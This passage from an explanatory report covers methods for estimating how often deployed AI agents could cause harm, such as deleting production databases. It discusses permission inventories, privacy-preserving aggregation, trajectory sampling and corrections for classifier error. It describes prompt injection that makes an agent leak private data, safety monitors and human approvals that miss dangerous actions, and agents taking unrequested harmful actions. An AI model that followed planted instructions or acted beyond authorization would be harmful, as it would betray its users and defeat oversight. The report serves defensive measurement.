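The analyst could get the same 0.6% by counting the "yes" answers without clustering, but the clusters show where the opportunities are. Here, updates to live services make up 6% of the episodes and contain half of the opportunities, so they would be a good place to tighten permissions.

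Anthropic similarly recommends using fixed categories to measure how often something occurs and clusters to understand what each category contains. Cluster sizes are unreliable measures of how common something is because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

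### What an aggregation threshold hides

The last type of work in the table consists of many small clusters, each from a single customer. An aggregation threshold would remove them all, leaving 400 of the 600 opportunities. Dividing 400 by the full 100,000 episodes gives a rate of 0.4%, a third below the true rate of 0.6%.

Dividing by the 96,000 visible episodes gives 0.42%, which is barely better. This correction would work only if hidden episodes were as likely as visible ones to contain an opportunity, and in this example they are 12 times as likely. Something similar could happen in practice, because many people ask for the same kinds of code edits, while an agent connected to a company's own live systems may have a workflow that nobody else uses.

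If the operator reports how many episodes it suppressed, readers can at least put limits on the rate. With 4,000 suppressed episodes, the rate must be between 0.4%, if none of them contained an opportunity, and 4.4%, if all of them did. This range is wide but more informative than 0.4% alone.

The undercount also depends on how Anthropic handles small clusters. It merges some into larger ones, which keeps their episodes in the count but can put unrelated activities under one description. Staff also review the clusters before sharing them with outside researchers. For METR's study, they redacted or removed clusters covering 2.96% of conversations, which is almost five times the opportunity rate in the example.

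Changing the minimum number of users per cluster can create false trends. Privacy testers at Imperial College London could not identify any users from the pilot's clusters, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum substantially. This should improve privacy, but a rate calculated from the visible clusters could then fall even if agents had just as many opportunities to do harm as before.

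The operator can solve this by counting the opportunities before suppressing any clusters, then releasing only the total. In the example, it would report 600 episodes out of 100,000. If those episodes came from 60 customers, the total could meet a minimum number of customers even though many individual workflows could not.

Anthropic already has most of what it would need to do this, because its tool can tally multiple-choice answers. For safety investigations, a few authorized staff can also run Clio without the aggregation thresholds. The total would still leave out customers whose traffic never enters the sample.

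Publishing the total alongside the visible clusters can undo some of the protection. If the total is 600 opportunities and the visible clusters contain 400, a reader can work out that the hidden workflows contained 200. If only one customer's workflow was hidden, this would reveal that customer's exact count. Anthropic gives a similar example: if 70% of 100 conversations are reported as showing low frustration and 29% as showing medium frustration, a reader can infer that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration.

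### What an average hides

Averaging can also hide opportunities for harm in a cluster that is large enough to publish. The autonomy study averaged its 1-to-10 risk scores within each cluster. If 1% of the actions in a cluster score 9 and the other 99% score 1, the average is 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.08, which makes the cluster look almost harmless.

A cluster in which 8% of actions score 2 and the rest score 1 also averages 1.08. With 10,000 actions in each, the previous cluster has 100 very risky actions and this one has none. Anthropic acknowledges that its averages can obscure the deployments with the most risk and autonomy. Publishing the share of actions at or above a fixed score, such as 7, would be better. That share would be 1% in the previous cluster and 0% in this one.

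Like the separate figures for irreversible calls and human involvement, separate averages for risk and autonomy don't show how often the two occur together. The opportunity facet therefore covers the harm and the human check in a single question.

Cluster descriptions tend to err in the opposite direction. Clio's instructions favor names that clearly describe harmful behavior, and Anthropic says a cluster's name can sound more severe than its typical conversation. A cluster could therefore have an alarming name and a reassuring average, and neither would show how many episodes contained an opportunity for harm.

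### Differential privacy

Releasing only a total may not protect customers' privacy. If one customer joins between two reports, the change in the total may reveal roughly how many opportunities for harm that customer's agents had. Differential privacy limits this kind of leak, usually by adding random noise to the results.

A method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one contributor's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise. The data added or removed can be a single conversation or everything from one user, and protecting everything from one user is much harder.

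Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a differentially private system modeled on Clio. It adds noise when it chooses the cluster centers and measures the cluster sizes, then drops clusters that appear too small. A model writes each description using only keywords from a predefined set, which the system selects using noisy counts. The researchers tested how many topics from an ordinary Clio-style system their version could recover:

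| Privacy level | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy level to 300 at the high level. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically excludes some types of conversation, but they could not tell which. The remaining summaries still read well, and a model rated them better than the ordinary system's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, so readers might not notice how much was missing.

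URANIA's guarantee covers one conversation at a time. A customer whose agent runs every night contributes about 30 episodes a month, so the guarantee for that customer as a whole is much weaker.

Most of this loss comes from trying to discover and describe clusters, which estimating an opportunity rate doesn't require. In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) argues that cluster statistics measure concepts chosen in advance poorly, because records about the same concept can end up in different clusters and the clusters can change from one analysis to the next. Razeghi's method instead scores every record against a fixed list of concepts, limits how much each user can contribute, and adds noise to the totals.

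Google already uses a similar approach for its Recorder app on Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a model sorts transcripts into topics inside a protected part of a server that Google cannot inspect. Google receives only a noisy total for each topic, with a privacy guarantee of ε = 1. The paper describes this guarantee as applying to each user, but *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system currently treats each upload from a device as a separate contributor. This difference would matter for a company whose agent runs thousands of times.

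For a single count, the loss of accuracy is easy to calculate. A standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. If each contributor can add at most B to the count, the noise is within about 3B/ε of zero 95% of the time. When the contributor is a single episode, B is 1. With ε = 1, the count of 600 would usually be off by no more than 3, so the estimated rate would still be almost exactly 0.6%.

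Protecting whole customers is more expensive, because the operator has to cap how many episodes it counts from each one. Suppose that 10 customers have 50 opportunities each and another 50 customers have two each, for a total of 600. With ε = 1, the choice of cap has a large effect:

| Maximum counted per customer | Count before noise | 95% range after noise | Estimated opportunity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
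| 2 | 120 | 114 to 126 | 0.11% to 0.13% |
| 10 | 200 | 170 to 230 | 0.17% to 0.23% |
| 50 | 600 | 450 to 750 | 0.45% to 0.75% |

The lower caps give precise estimates that are far too low, because they discard most of the opportunities from the heaviest users. A cap of 50 keeps every opportunity but adds more noise, which matters less as the number of customers grows. With 100 times as many customers of the same kind, the count would be 60,000 and the noise would still usually be within 150, or 0.25% of the count.

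Differential privacy doesn't correct the model's labelling errors and can make them harder to fix, because an analyst who rewords the question and reruns it on the same episodes releases more information about the same customers. Google's system therefore limits how many times it can use each upload. An operator that wants to refine its opportunity question over several weeks, as Anthropic's researchers do, should do so on test data and save the real episodes for the final version.

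## Inventories of tools and permissions

A permission inventory lists what each agent could do, given its tools, credentials and approval rules, whereas logs and clusters record what agents did. An operator can compile one without reading anyone's conversations, even for an agent that hasn't run yet. It gives a rate of reachable opportunities, which is also an upper bound on the rate of present ones.

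### Building an inventory

The operator makes one entry for each configuration of the agent, since two customers can run the same product with very different access. Each entry covers four things:

- the tools the agent can use, including those of its subagents
- the credentials it holds or could find, and what each one permits
- the systems and websites it can connect to
- the actions that need approval, and who gives it

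The operator then picks a harm and works backwards to the conditions it requires. In the running example, the agent can delete production data only if it has a tool that can send the command, a credential that permits deletion, and a network connection to the database, and if no check would stop it. Because all four conditions must hold, rating each tool separately isn't enough.

The last step is to weight each entry by its number of episodes. Suppose the operator finds 400 configurations, and 20 of them (5%) include credentials that can write to production. If those 20 include busy automated jobs and account for 200,000 of the million monthly episodes, agents have such a credential in 20% of episodes.

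### Combinations of permissions

Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) describes the best-known dangerous combination of permissions: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and a way to send information out. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read, so an agent with all three permissions can read a malicious instruction, collect private data and send it to the attacker.

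To find this combination, an operator can mark what each tool contributes:

| Tool | Private data | Text an attacker could have written | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search internal documents | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Read email | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fetch a web page | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send email | No | No | Yes |

An agent that can search internal documents and fetch web pages has the full set: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Fetching a page counts as a way to send data out because the agent can put the data in the address it requests.

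A single connection can be enough to let an agent leak private data. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools. Willison points out that GitHub's own MCP server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and could publish what it found in a pull request.

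Permission rules also interact. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a documentation page for Claude Code, describes rules that allow an action, deny it or require the agent to ask. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A user can limit the built-in web tool to one site, but an agent that may also run shell commands can reach any other site with a different program. A rule against reading a file of passwords doesn't stop a Python script from opening it.

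An operator who copied these rules into an inventory line by line would wrongly record one permitted website and a protected password file. Written instructions such as "never touch production" don't belong in the approval column either, because they influence what the model tries to do but Claude Code doesn't enforce them.

### Tools that developers publish

Outsiders can't see most companies' configurations, but they can study the tools developers publish. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A model sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending a payment. Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the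 time.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. They make up only 36% of the published tools, so weighting by use makes a big difference here too. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

Stein measured "use" by downloads, which could be matched to only 3,854 of the servers. A download records an installation rather than a tool call, but the study counts each one as a single use of every tool on the server. If a server offers seven tools for reading a calendar and three for changing it, 1,000 downloads count as 3,000 uses of action tools, even if every agent only reads the calendar. A company that reinstalls the server for each automated job could add thousands of downloads, while someone who installs it once and uses it every day adds one. The 65% is therefore evidence of a shift in what developers install,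 but it doesn't measure the share of episodes in which an agent could change something.

Stein also estimated how much is at stake in the work each tool supports. A model matched the tools to tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Each occupation in O\*NET has a score from 0 to 100, based on a survey of workers about how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools support occupations with medium scores (50 to 75), such as computer systems administration. Unusually many finance tools support occupations that score above 75.

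This score is assigned to the occupation, so it can be too high or too low for a particular tool. Medical tools support a high-stakes occupation, but they typically process images rather than authorize prescriptions. A tool that can erase a company's database might get only a medium score because systems administrators would use it.

The study is probably most useful to an operator as a guide to which harms to look for. The number of MCP servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, so an operator that chose its list of harms in early 2025 could easily have left out payments. The data doesn't include private tools, and Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

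A list of tools is less informative when it includes general-purpose tools. Their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%, and Stein expects tool tracking to provide less and less information about particular industries if the trend continues. The same problem arises inside a company, because once an agent has a shell, its other tools add little to what it can do, and its credentials and network access matter much more.

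### Reading an agent's source code

Source code can show whether an agent has such a general-purpose tool and whether it has to consult anyone before using it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, inspected ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents. They read the orchestration code, which connects the model to its tools and users, and scored five attributes without running the agents:

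| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Middle | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code | 8 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Isolated from the host machine | Full access to the internet and the host machine | 7 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit | No limit | 3 |
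| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 7 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 0 |

Five of the ten applications score highest on actions, environment and human involvement. They can run any code on the host machine without consulting anyone. Whether they could delete a production database depends on the credentials on that machine, which may not appear in the orchestration code.

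Most of the scores come from a few settings that are easy to search for. AutoGen's human input setting, for example, can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Cihon and colleagues hope to scale up the method by having AI do the grading.

Some attributes were hard to score consistently. Three researchers scored every application, and their agreement was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It was only 0.30 for actions, the attribute an inventory most needs. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or use a second framework, so the AutoGen settings don't always show what the agent can do. The score may also be low partly because the measure tends to fall when most applications are in one category, as eight of the ten were here.

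A score for human involvement also doesn't show what the person is approving. An agent that asks before every mouse click and one that asks only after trying several tools both count as having a human in the loop. Customers configure many of these applications for themselves, so the published code may not match what a particular customer runs.

### What users allow Claude Code to do

A developer can use data from its own product to count how many people use each setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing at least some shell commands without approval. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. The article doesn't specify whether these percentages are of all active users or only of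 those with a rule, so the two groups together make up either 48% or about 24% of active users.

The most useful figure for estimating an opportunity rate is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all permission prompts. This is a share of sessions, whereas the 49.5% figure is a share of users, and heavy Claude Code users account for many more sessions than others. But bypass mode removes only the approval step. Anthropic advises using it in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage, and a session that follows this advice has no opportunity to delete production data.

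Outside researchers have looked for similar permissions in public files. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined 2,660 agent setups on GitHub. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 personal Claude Code settings files that developers had published there. The results vary widely:

| Source | Permission granted without approval | Share |
|---|---|---|
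| Kapner and colleagues | Any shell command, or broad use of a program that can run code | 2.5% of all setups |
| Kapner and colleagues | The same | 12.6% of setups with settings files or similar components |
| UpGuard | Any Python program | 14.5% of settings files |
| Anthropic | Any program in a language such as Python | 43% of users, possibly only of those with a rule |

The shares vary partly because their denominators differ. Most of the 2,660 setups contain no component that could grant the permission, so the share is five times as high when only setups with such a component are counted. Each UpGuard file covers one project, so a developer who allows Python in one of ten projects adds ten files to UpGuard's sample, only one of which allows it. Anthropic would count the same developer as one user who allows Python. The samples also differ, since people may tidy up a setup before sharing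 it. None of these shares is weighted by the number of episodes.

### Listed and actual permissions

A permission in a settings file may not have the effect it appears to have. The `find` command searches for files but can also delete them or run other programs, so UpGuard counted a rule allowing it as dangerous. The rule appeared in 29.0% of the settings files. But in Claude Code, the rule doesn't cover the forms of `find` that delete files or run programs.

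Kapner and colleagues initially made the same mistake. They had written a second program to check their scanner, but they built the same misreading of the rule into both programs, so the check didn't catch it. They found the error by reading Claude Code's documentation and removed 62 findings. A company that builds two inventories to cross-check its results could make a similar mistake if the same team interprets the rules for both.

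The approval setting on a user's screen may not match what the agent does. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", once created an email draft without asking, and the browser's record of the call was marked as needing no approval. ChatGPT normally asked before using a connected service, but in agent mode, where it controls a remote browser, it opened Gmail without asking. The tests were small and both products may have changed since, but an operator can repeat them by having an agent attempt a harmless action that should need approval.

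An operator that inventories credentials by searching only its password manager would miss any stored in an agent's settings files. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a search of about 46,500 published software packages, 428 of which contained a Claude Code settings file. Thirty-three of those files included credentials, and in some cases a permission rule itself contained a username and password.

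Permissions can also change without anyone editing a file. Among the setups with MCP servers that Kapner and colleagues examined, 24.5% named at least one server package without pinning it to a specific version, so the agent may get a newer version with different tools.

The biggest recent change came on August 14, 2026, when Claude Code made auto mode its default, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The change first applied to individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps. Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, with some exceptions. Scripted runs start in manual mode, which denies any call that needs approval unless the operator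 has provided a way to approve it.

These changes also affect existing rules. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any rule broad enough to allow all Python programs, then applies it again if the user switches to another mode. The same settings file can therefore give an agent different permissions in different sessions. The June figures predate these changes. Users who had already chosen a default mode could keep it, and Anthropic hasn't said how many sessions still start in bypass mode.

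### Does an approval step remove an opportunity?

An approval step removes an opportunity for harm only if the person would refuse the harmful action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March 2026. The high rate could reflect carelessness, or careful review of requests that are nearly all safe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands.

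Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. But users can reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, so we should expect more rejections.

A better test is to show people a command that they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work on coding tasks. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

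The sample is large enough to give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 16%, but it is less clear how far the result applies to real work. The testers weren't in their own codebases and had nothing to lose if a database disappeared. A developer who knows which server is live might do better. Developers might also do worse, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and real dangerous commands can be much less obvious. It's hard to say which way the result is biased, but it would have to be very far off for a routine prompt to count as a reliable check.

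One way to include imperfect checks is to add a term to the identity:

expected harmful actions = episodes × opportunity rate × propensity × share of harmful actions that the check misses

Here the opportunity rate includes episodes with a check. If users miss 86.4% of harmful actions, as the testers did, the prompt prevents only about one harmful action in seven, and about one in 20 late in a long session.

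Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, but it isn't a human check. Under the running example's definition, replacing a person with a model could therefore increase the number of opportunities even if fewer deletions followed. An inventory should record what kind of check each configuration has, not just whether it has one. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

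### The ceiling in the running example

The inventory for the million monthly episodes might look like this:

| Can the agent write to production? | Check on a deletion | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | 800,000 |
| Yes | A database administrator must confirm it | 140,000 |
| Yes | The user clicks "approve" | 35,000 |
| Yes | None | 25,000 |

The operator counts the administrator's confirmation as an effective check, but not the user's click. That leaves 60,000 episodes with a reachable opportunity, so present opportunities can't exceed 6% of episodes. If the operator had also counted the click as effective, the ceiling would be 2.5%. If the administrators approve everything without looking, the ceiling would be 20%. The operator could test this by sending them a few fake deletion requests.

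If the inventory lists expired credentials, the 6% ceiling is higher than necessary but still valid, whereas omitting a credential, such as the token the PocketOS agent found, may make the ceiling too low. If 1% of the 800,000 supposedly safe episodes had a similar token within reach and no effective check, that would add 8,000 opportunities and raise the ceiling to 6.8%. An inventory can even be wrong about whether an agent has internet access.

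A correct ceiling can still be far above the rate of present opportunities. In the clustering example, the ceiling was 6% and the rate was 0.6%. With a propensity of one in 10,000, the ceiling implies six deletions a month and the rate implies 0.6. The lower figure is the better forecast of accidents, but a model that looks for ways to do harm could use all 60,000 episodes counted in the ceiling, and its propensity could also be much higher.

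## Reviewing a sample of trajectories

The month had at most 60,000 opportunities, one for each episode in the inventory, but the inventory can't be used to tell in how many of them the agent could have deleted production data. People have to read trajectories to find that out. They can't read all 60,000, so they read a sample, and the analyst estimates the total from what they find.

In simple random sampling, every episode has the same chance of selection, and the share of sampled episodes that contain an opportunity is the estimate for all episodes. This estimate is unbiased, but as *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes, its variance is high when the event being counted is rare. If 0.7% of the million logged episodes contain an opportunity, reviewers who read 1,500 should expect to find about ten with an opportunity and about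 1,490 without one. If they find ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.2%.

Sampling only from the 60,000 reachable episodes makes the estimate much more precise. If they contain 7,000 opportunities, the same 1,500 reviews would yield about 175, and the interval for the total would be roughly 6,000 to 8,000.

### Two-phase sampling

Two-phase sampling gives a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews. A classifier first sorts all the episodes into groups, and reviewers read a random sample from each group. The analyst then weights each finding by the inverse of its episode's chance of selection.

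In the running example, the classifier flags 10,000 of the 60,000 reachable episodes. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged episodes, or one in 20, so each opportunity they confirm counts as 20. They also read 1,000 of the 50,000 unflagged episodes, or one in 50, so each opportunity they confirm there counts as 50.

| Group | Episodes | Reviewed | Confirmed | Weight | Estimated opportunities | 95% interval |
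|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 20 | 6,000 | 5,600 to 6,400 |
| Unflagged | 50,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 600 to 1,500 |
| Both | 60,000 | 1,500 | 320 | | 7,000 | 6,400 to 7,700 |

The total of 7,000 is 0.7% of all logged episodes. The clustering example gave 0.6%, but only on the assumption that the model's labels were right. A simple random sample would need about 3,800 reviews to match this precision if drawn from the reachable episodes, and about 72,000 if drawn from the full million.

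The classifier doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, because the reviewers supply every label that goes into the estimate. A poor classifier only makes the interval wider. But every episode must have some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for leaving out a whole group.

The rule of three also applies to the 940,000 episodes that the inventory ruled out. If reviewers read 1,000 of those and found no opportunities, there could still be up to about 2,800 among the 940,000. Lowering that limit below 700, a tenth of the estimate, would take about 4,000 reviews that also found none. The 0.7% estimate therefore depends heavily on the inventory being right.

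In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) used two-phase sampling to study CLAUDE.md files, where developers write instructions for Claude Code. Yan wanted to know what share of the security rules in these files Claude Code could enforce with a built-in control, such as a permission rule. A model sorted 4,661 candidate instructions from 481 files into three groups: not about security, about security with a matching control, and about security without one. Two security practitioners both reviewed the same 60 instructions from each group, and Yan weighted the results by group size. By the strictest standard, only 4.4% of the security rules had a matching control.

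The group that was not about security held 3,791 instructions, and the practitioners read 60 of them, so each one they read stood for about 63. One wrong label in this sample therefore affects the estimate as much as mislabeling about 63 instructions.

If the classifier gives a score instead of a yes or no, the analyst can vary each trajectory's chance of selection continuously. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks a given policy. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and the system corrects for this by weighting each sampled item by the inverse of that chance. Adding risk scores to sampling by views raised the share of violations in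 the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

Favoring high-scoring items too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selecting items in proportion to their score made the interval 46% narrower, but using the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. With the fourth power, violations with low scores had almost no chance of selection, and any that were selected had weights so large that they dominated the estimate. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that no item's chance of selection falls to zero.

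### Reading only the flagged episodes

Spending all 1,500 reviews on flagged episodes would leave out every opportunity in the unflagged ones. Reviewers would find an opportunity in 60% of the episodes they read, and the resulting estimate of 6,000 would miss one opportunity in seven. They would also have no way to tell how many they had missed. If a tenth of the unflagged episodes contained an opportunity, the true total would be 11,000, but the reviewers would still find the same 60% and estimate 6,000.

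A count based on flagged episodes can also change when the number of opportunities for harm hasn't. Suppose the operator updates the classifier, and it now flags only 5,000 episodes, 90% of them correctly. The count falls from 6,000 to 4,500, although there are still 7,000 opportunities. Reviewers who also read unflagged episodes would notice the change, because the share of those episodes with an opportunity would rise from 2% to about 4.5%.

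Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it compared Claude Code sessions in auto mode with sessions in which people approved actions manually. It had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A score of 7 meant harm as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm at or above that level that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

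Those percentages don't show how common such harm is in all sessions, because the published comparison doesn't include how often the pipeline flags each kind of session. If it flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, the harm would appear in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, making it more common in auto mode. There's no particular reason to think the flagging rates differ that much, but a sample of unflagged sessions would have helped establish which kind of session has more harm.

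### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Reading 1,500 trajectories every month takes a lot of work. But an analyst can also use the first month's reviews to measure the classifier's accuracy, and then correct the classifier's counts in later months accordingly.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. In the running example it is 6,000 out of 7,000, or 86%. Specificity is the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged. Of the 53,000 reachable episodes without an opportunity, it left 49,000 unflagged, so its specificity is 92.5%. The flagged rate is a mixture of correct and false flags:

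flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' output.

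Suppose the classifier flags 13,000 of 60,000 reachable episodes the next month, or 21.7%. The formula gives a true rate of 18.1%, or about 10,800 opportunities. This estimate is right only if the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed. If the 3,000 extra flags all came from a new customer whose harmless commands look dangerous, specificity has fallen and the true number is still 7,000.

### Error rates of the auto mode classifier

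The correction is much more fragile when the true rate is very low. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode illustrates this. In tests Anthropic reported in March 2026, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, based on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had been overeager.

These rates are the combined result of two stages. A fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower stage then uses reasoning to review the flagged actions, which clears most of the false alarms but also lets through some overeager actions the filter had caught.

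Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of a million actions, the classifier would flag 830 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and 3,996 of the 999,000 harmless ones. It would therefore flag 0.48% of all actions, almost five times the true rate of dangerous actions, and only about one flag in six would be correct.

The Rogan–Gladen correction turns the 0.48% back into 0.1%, provided that the false-positive rate is exactly 0.4%. Here is what happens if it isn't:

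| Actual false-positive rate | Corrected true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.22% |
| 0.4% | 0.10% |
| 0.5% | Below zero |

An error of 0.1 percentage points can therefore double the estimate or reduce it to zero, and chance alone could easily produce an error that large. A rate of 0.4% on 10,000 calls means about 40 flags, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%.

The 17% miss rate looks much less certain, since it is based on nine misses in 52 cases and has an interval of about 9% to 30%. But it matters far less here, because the corrected rate only moves between 0.09% and 0.12% over that whole range. An analyst estimating a rare event should therefore spend most of the checking effort on harmless cases, to measure the false-positive rate precisely. Dobi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Pinterest, where they tune the labelling model mainly to avoid false positives. They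 point out that at a true rate of 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

Each of Anthropic's test sets also has a weakness that more data wouldn't fix. If one in 1,000 of the employees' tool calls was dangerous, the 10,000 calls included about ten dangerous ones, and about eight of the 40 flags were correct. Counting those eight as false alarms would give a false-positive rate of 0.4% when the real rate was 0.32%. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked the flagged calls. The 52 overeager actions were ones that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those may well be harder for the classifier to detect too.

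More fundamentally, these error rates are for attempted actions, not opportunities. The classifier checks whether the user authorized what the agent is about to do. If an agent finds a working key to a live database and doesn't use it, even a perfect classifier of this kind would not flag the episode, because there is no dangerous action to block. The key would also be missing from the classifier's input, because Anthropic strips out tool results. An operator who wants to count opportunities needs a classifier whose input includes tool results, and has to measure that classifier's error rates separately.

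### When the correction fails

An error rate measured in one setting can be far off in another. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) ran one safety system on two public benchmarks. It caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, which covers crimes such as harassment and cybercrime. In AgentDojo, where planted instructions turn an agent against the company that uses it, the system caught only four of 27 attacks (14.8%). Zhang and Jiang attribute the gap to rules written for particular tools, because a general language model did about equally well on both kinds of harm.

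If that system flagged 0.5% of a company's actions with no false alarms, the corrected rate would be 0.5% using the sensitivity from AgentHarm and 3.4% using the one from AgentDojo. Anthropic's figures also vary. Its classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data, and a later version missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic warns that the 7% shouldn't be read as the miss rate on real traffic.

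Even error rates from the right setting can be useless if they are based on a handful of cases. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to film recommendations from the MovieLens dataset. It estimated its AI judge's specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points, sets negative results to zero. That is reasonable for reporting, but a reported 0% can mean that there were too few occurrences to measure with the classifier used.

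If a classifier never flags anything, reviewers have no flags to correct. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, the agent's automated quality gate reported no failures, while human review found 23 distinct defects. An AI judge also rated the conversations, but its ratings did not affect the gate, which responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate still passed all of them. An operator whose dashboard shows zero flagged opportunities should first check what triggers a flag.

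The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) considers an alternative called PPI++, which avoids the division. It starts with the rate that people found in a reviewed random sample and adjusts it for how unusual that sample looks to the classifier:

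estimate = reviewed rate + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the reviewed sample)

The analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For example, suppose reviewers find opportunities in 12% of a random sample of reachable episodes. The classifier flags 17.5% of that sample but only 16.7% of all reachable episodes, so the sample probably contains slightly too many opportunities. With λ at 0.58, the estimate falls by 0.58 times the 0.8-point difference, to about 11.5%. But PPI++ requires reviewing new episodes from the traffic being measured, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old error rates if the classifier still behaves the same way.

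A classifier's flags can be much less accurate in production than in a test if dangerous actions are rarer in production. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking labels on a balanced set, with examples from each class. If half of the actions in a test set were dangerous, over 99% of the auto mode classifier's flags would be right. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of its flags would be right. A balanced set works well for measuring sensitivity and specificity, but the share of correct flags has to come from real traffic or from weighted results.

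### Disagreement between reviewers

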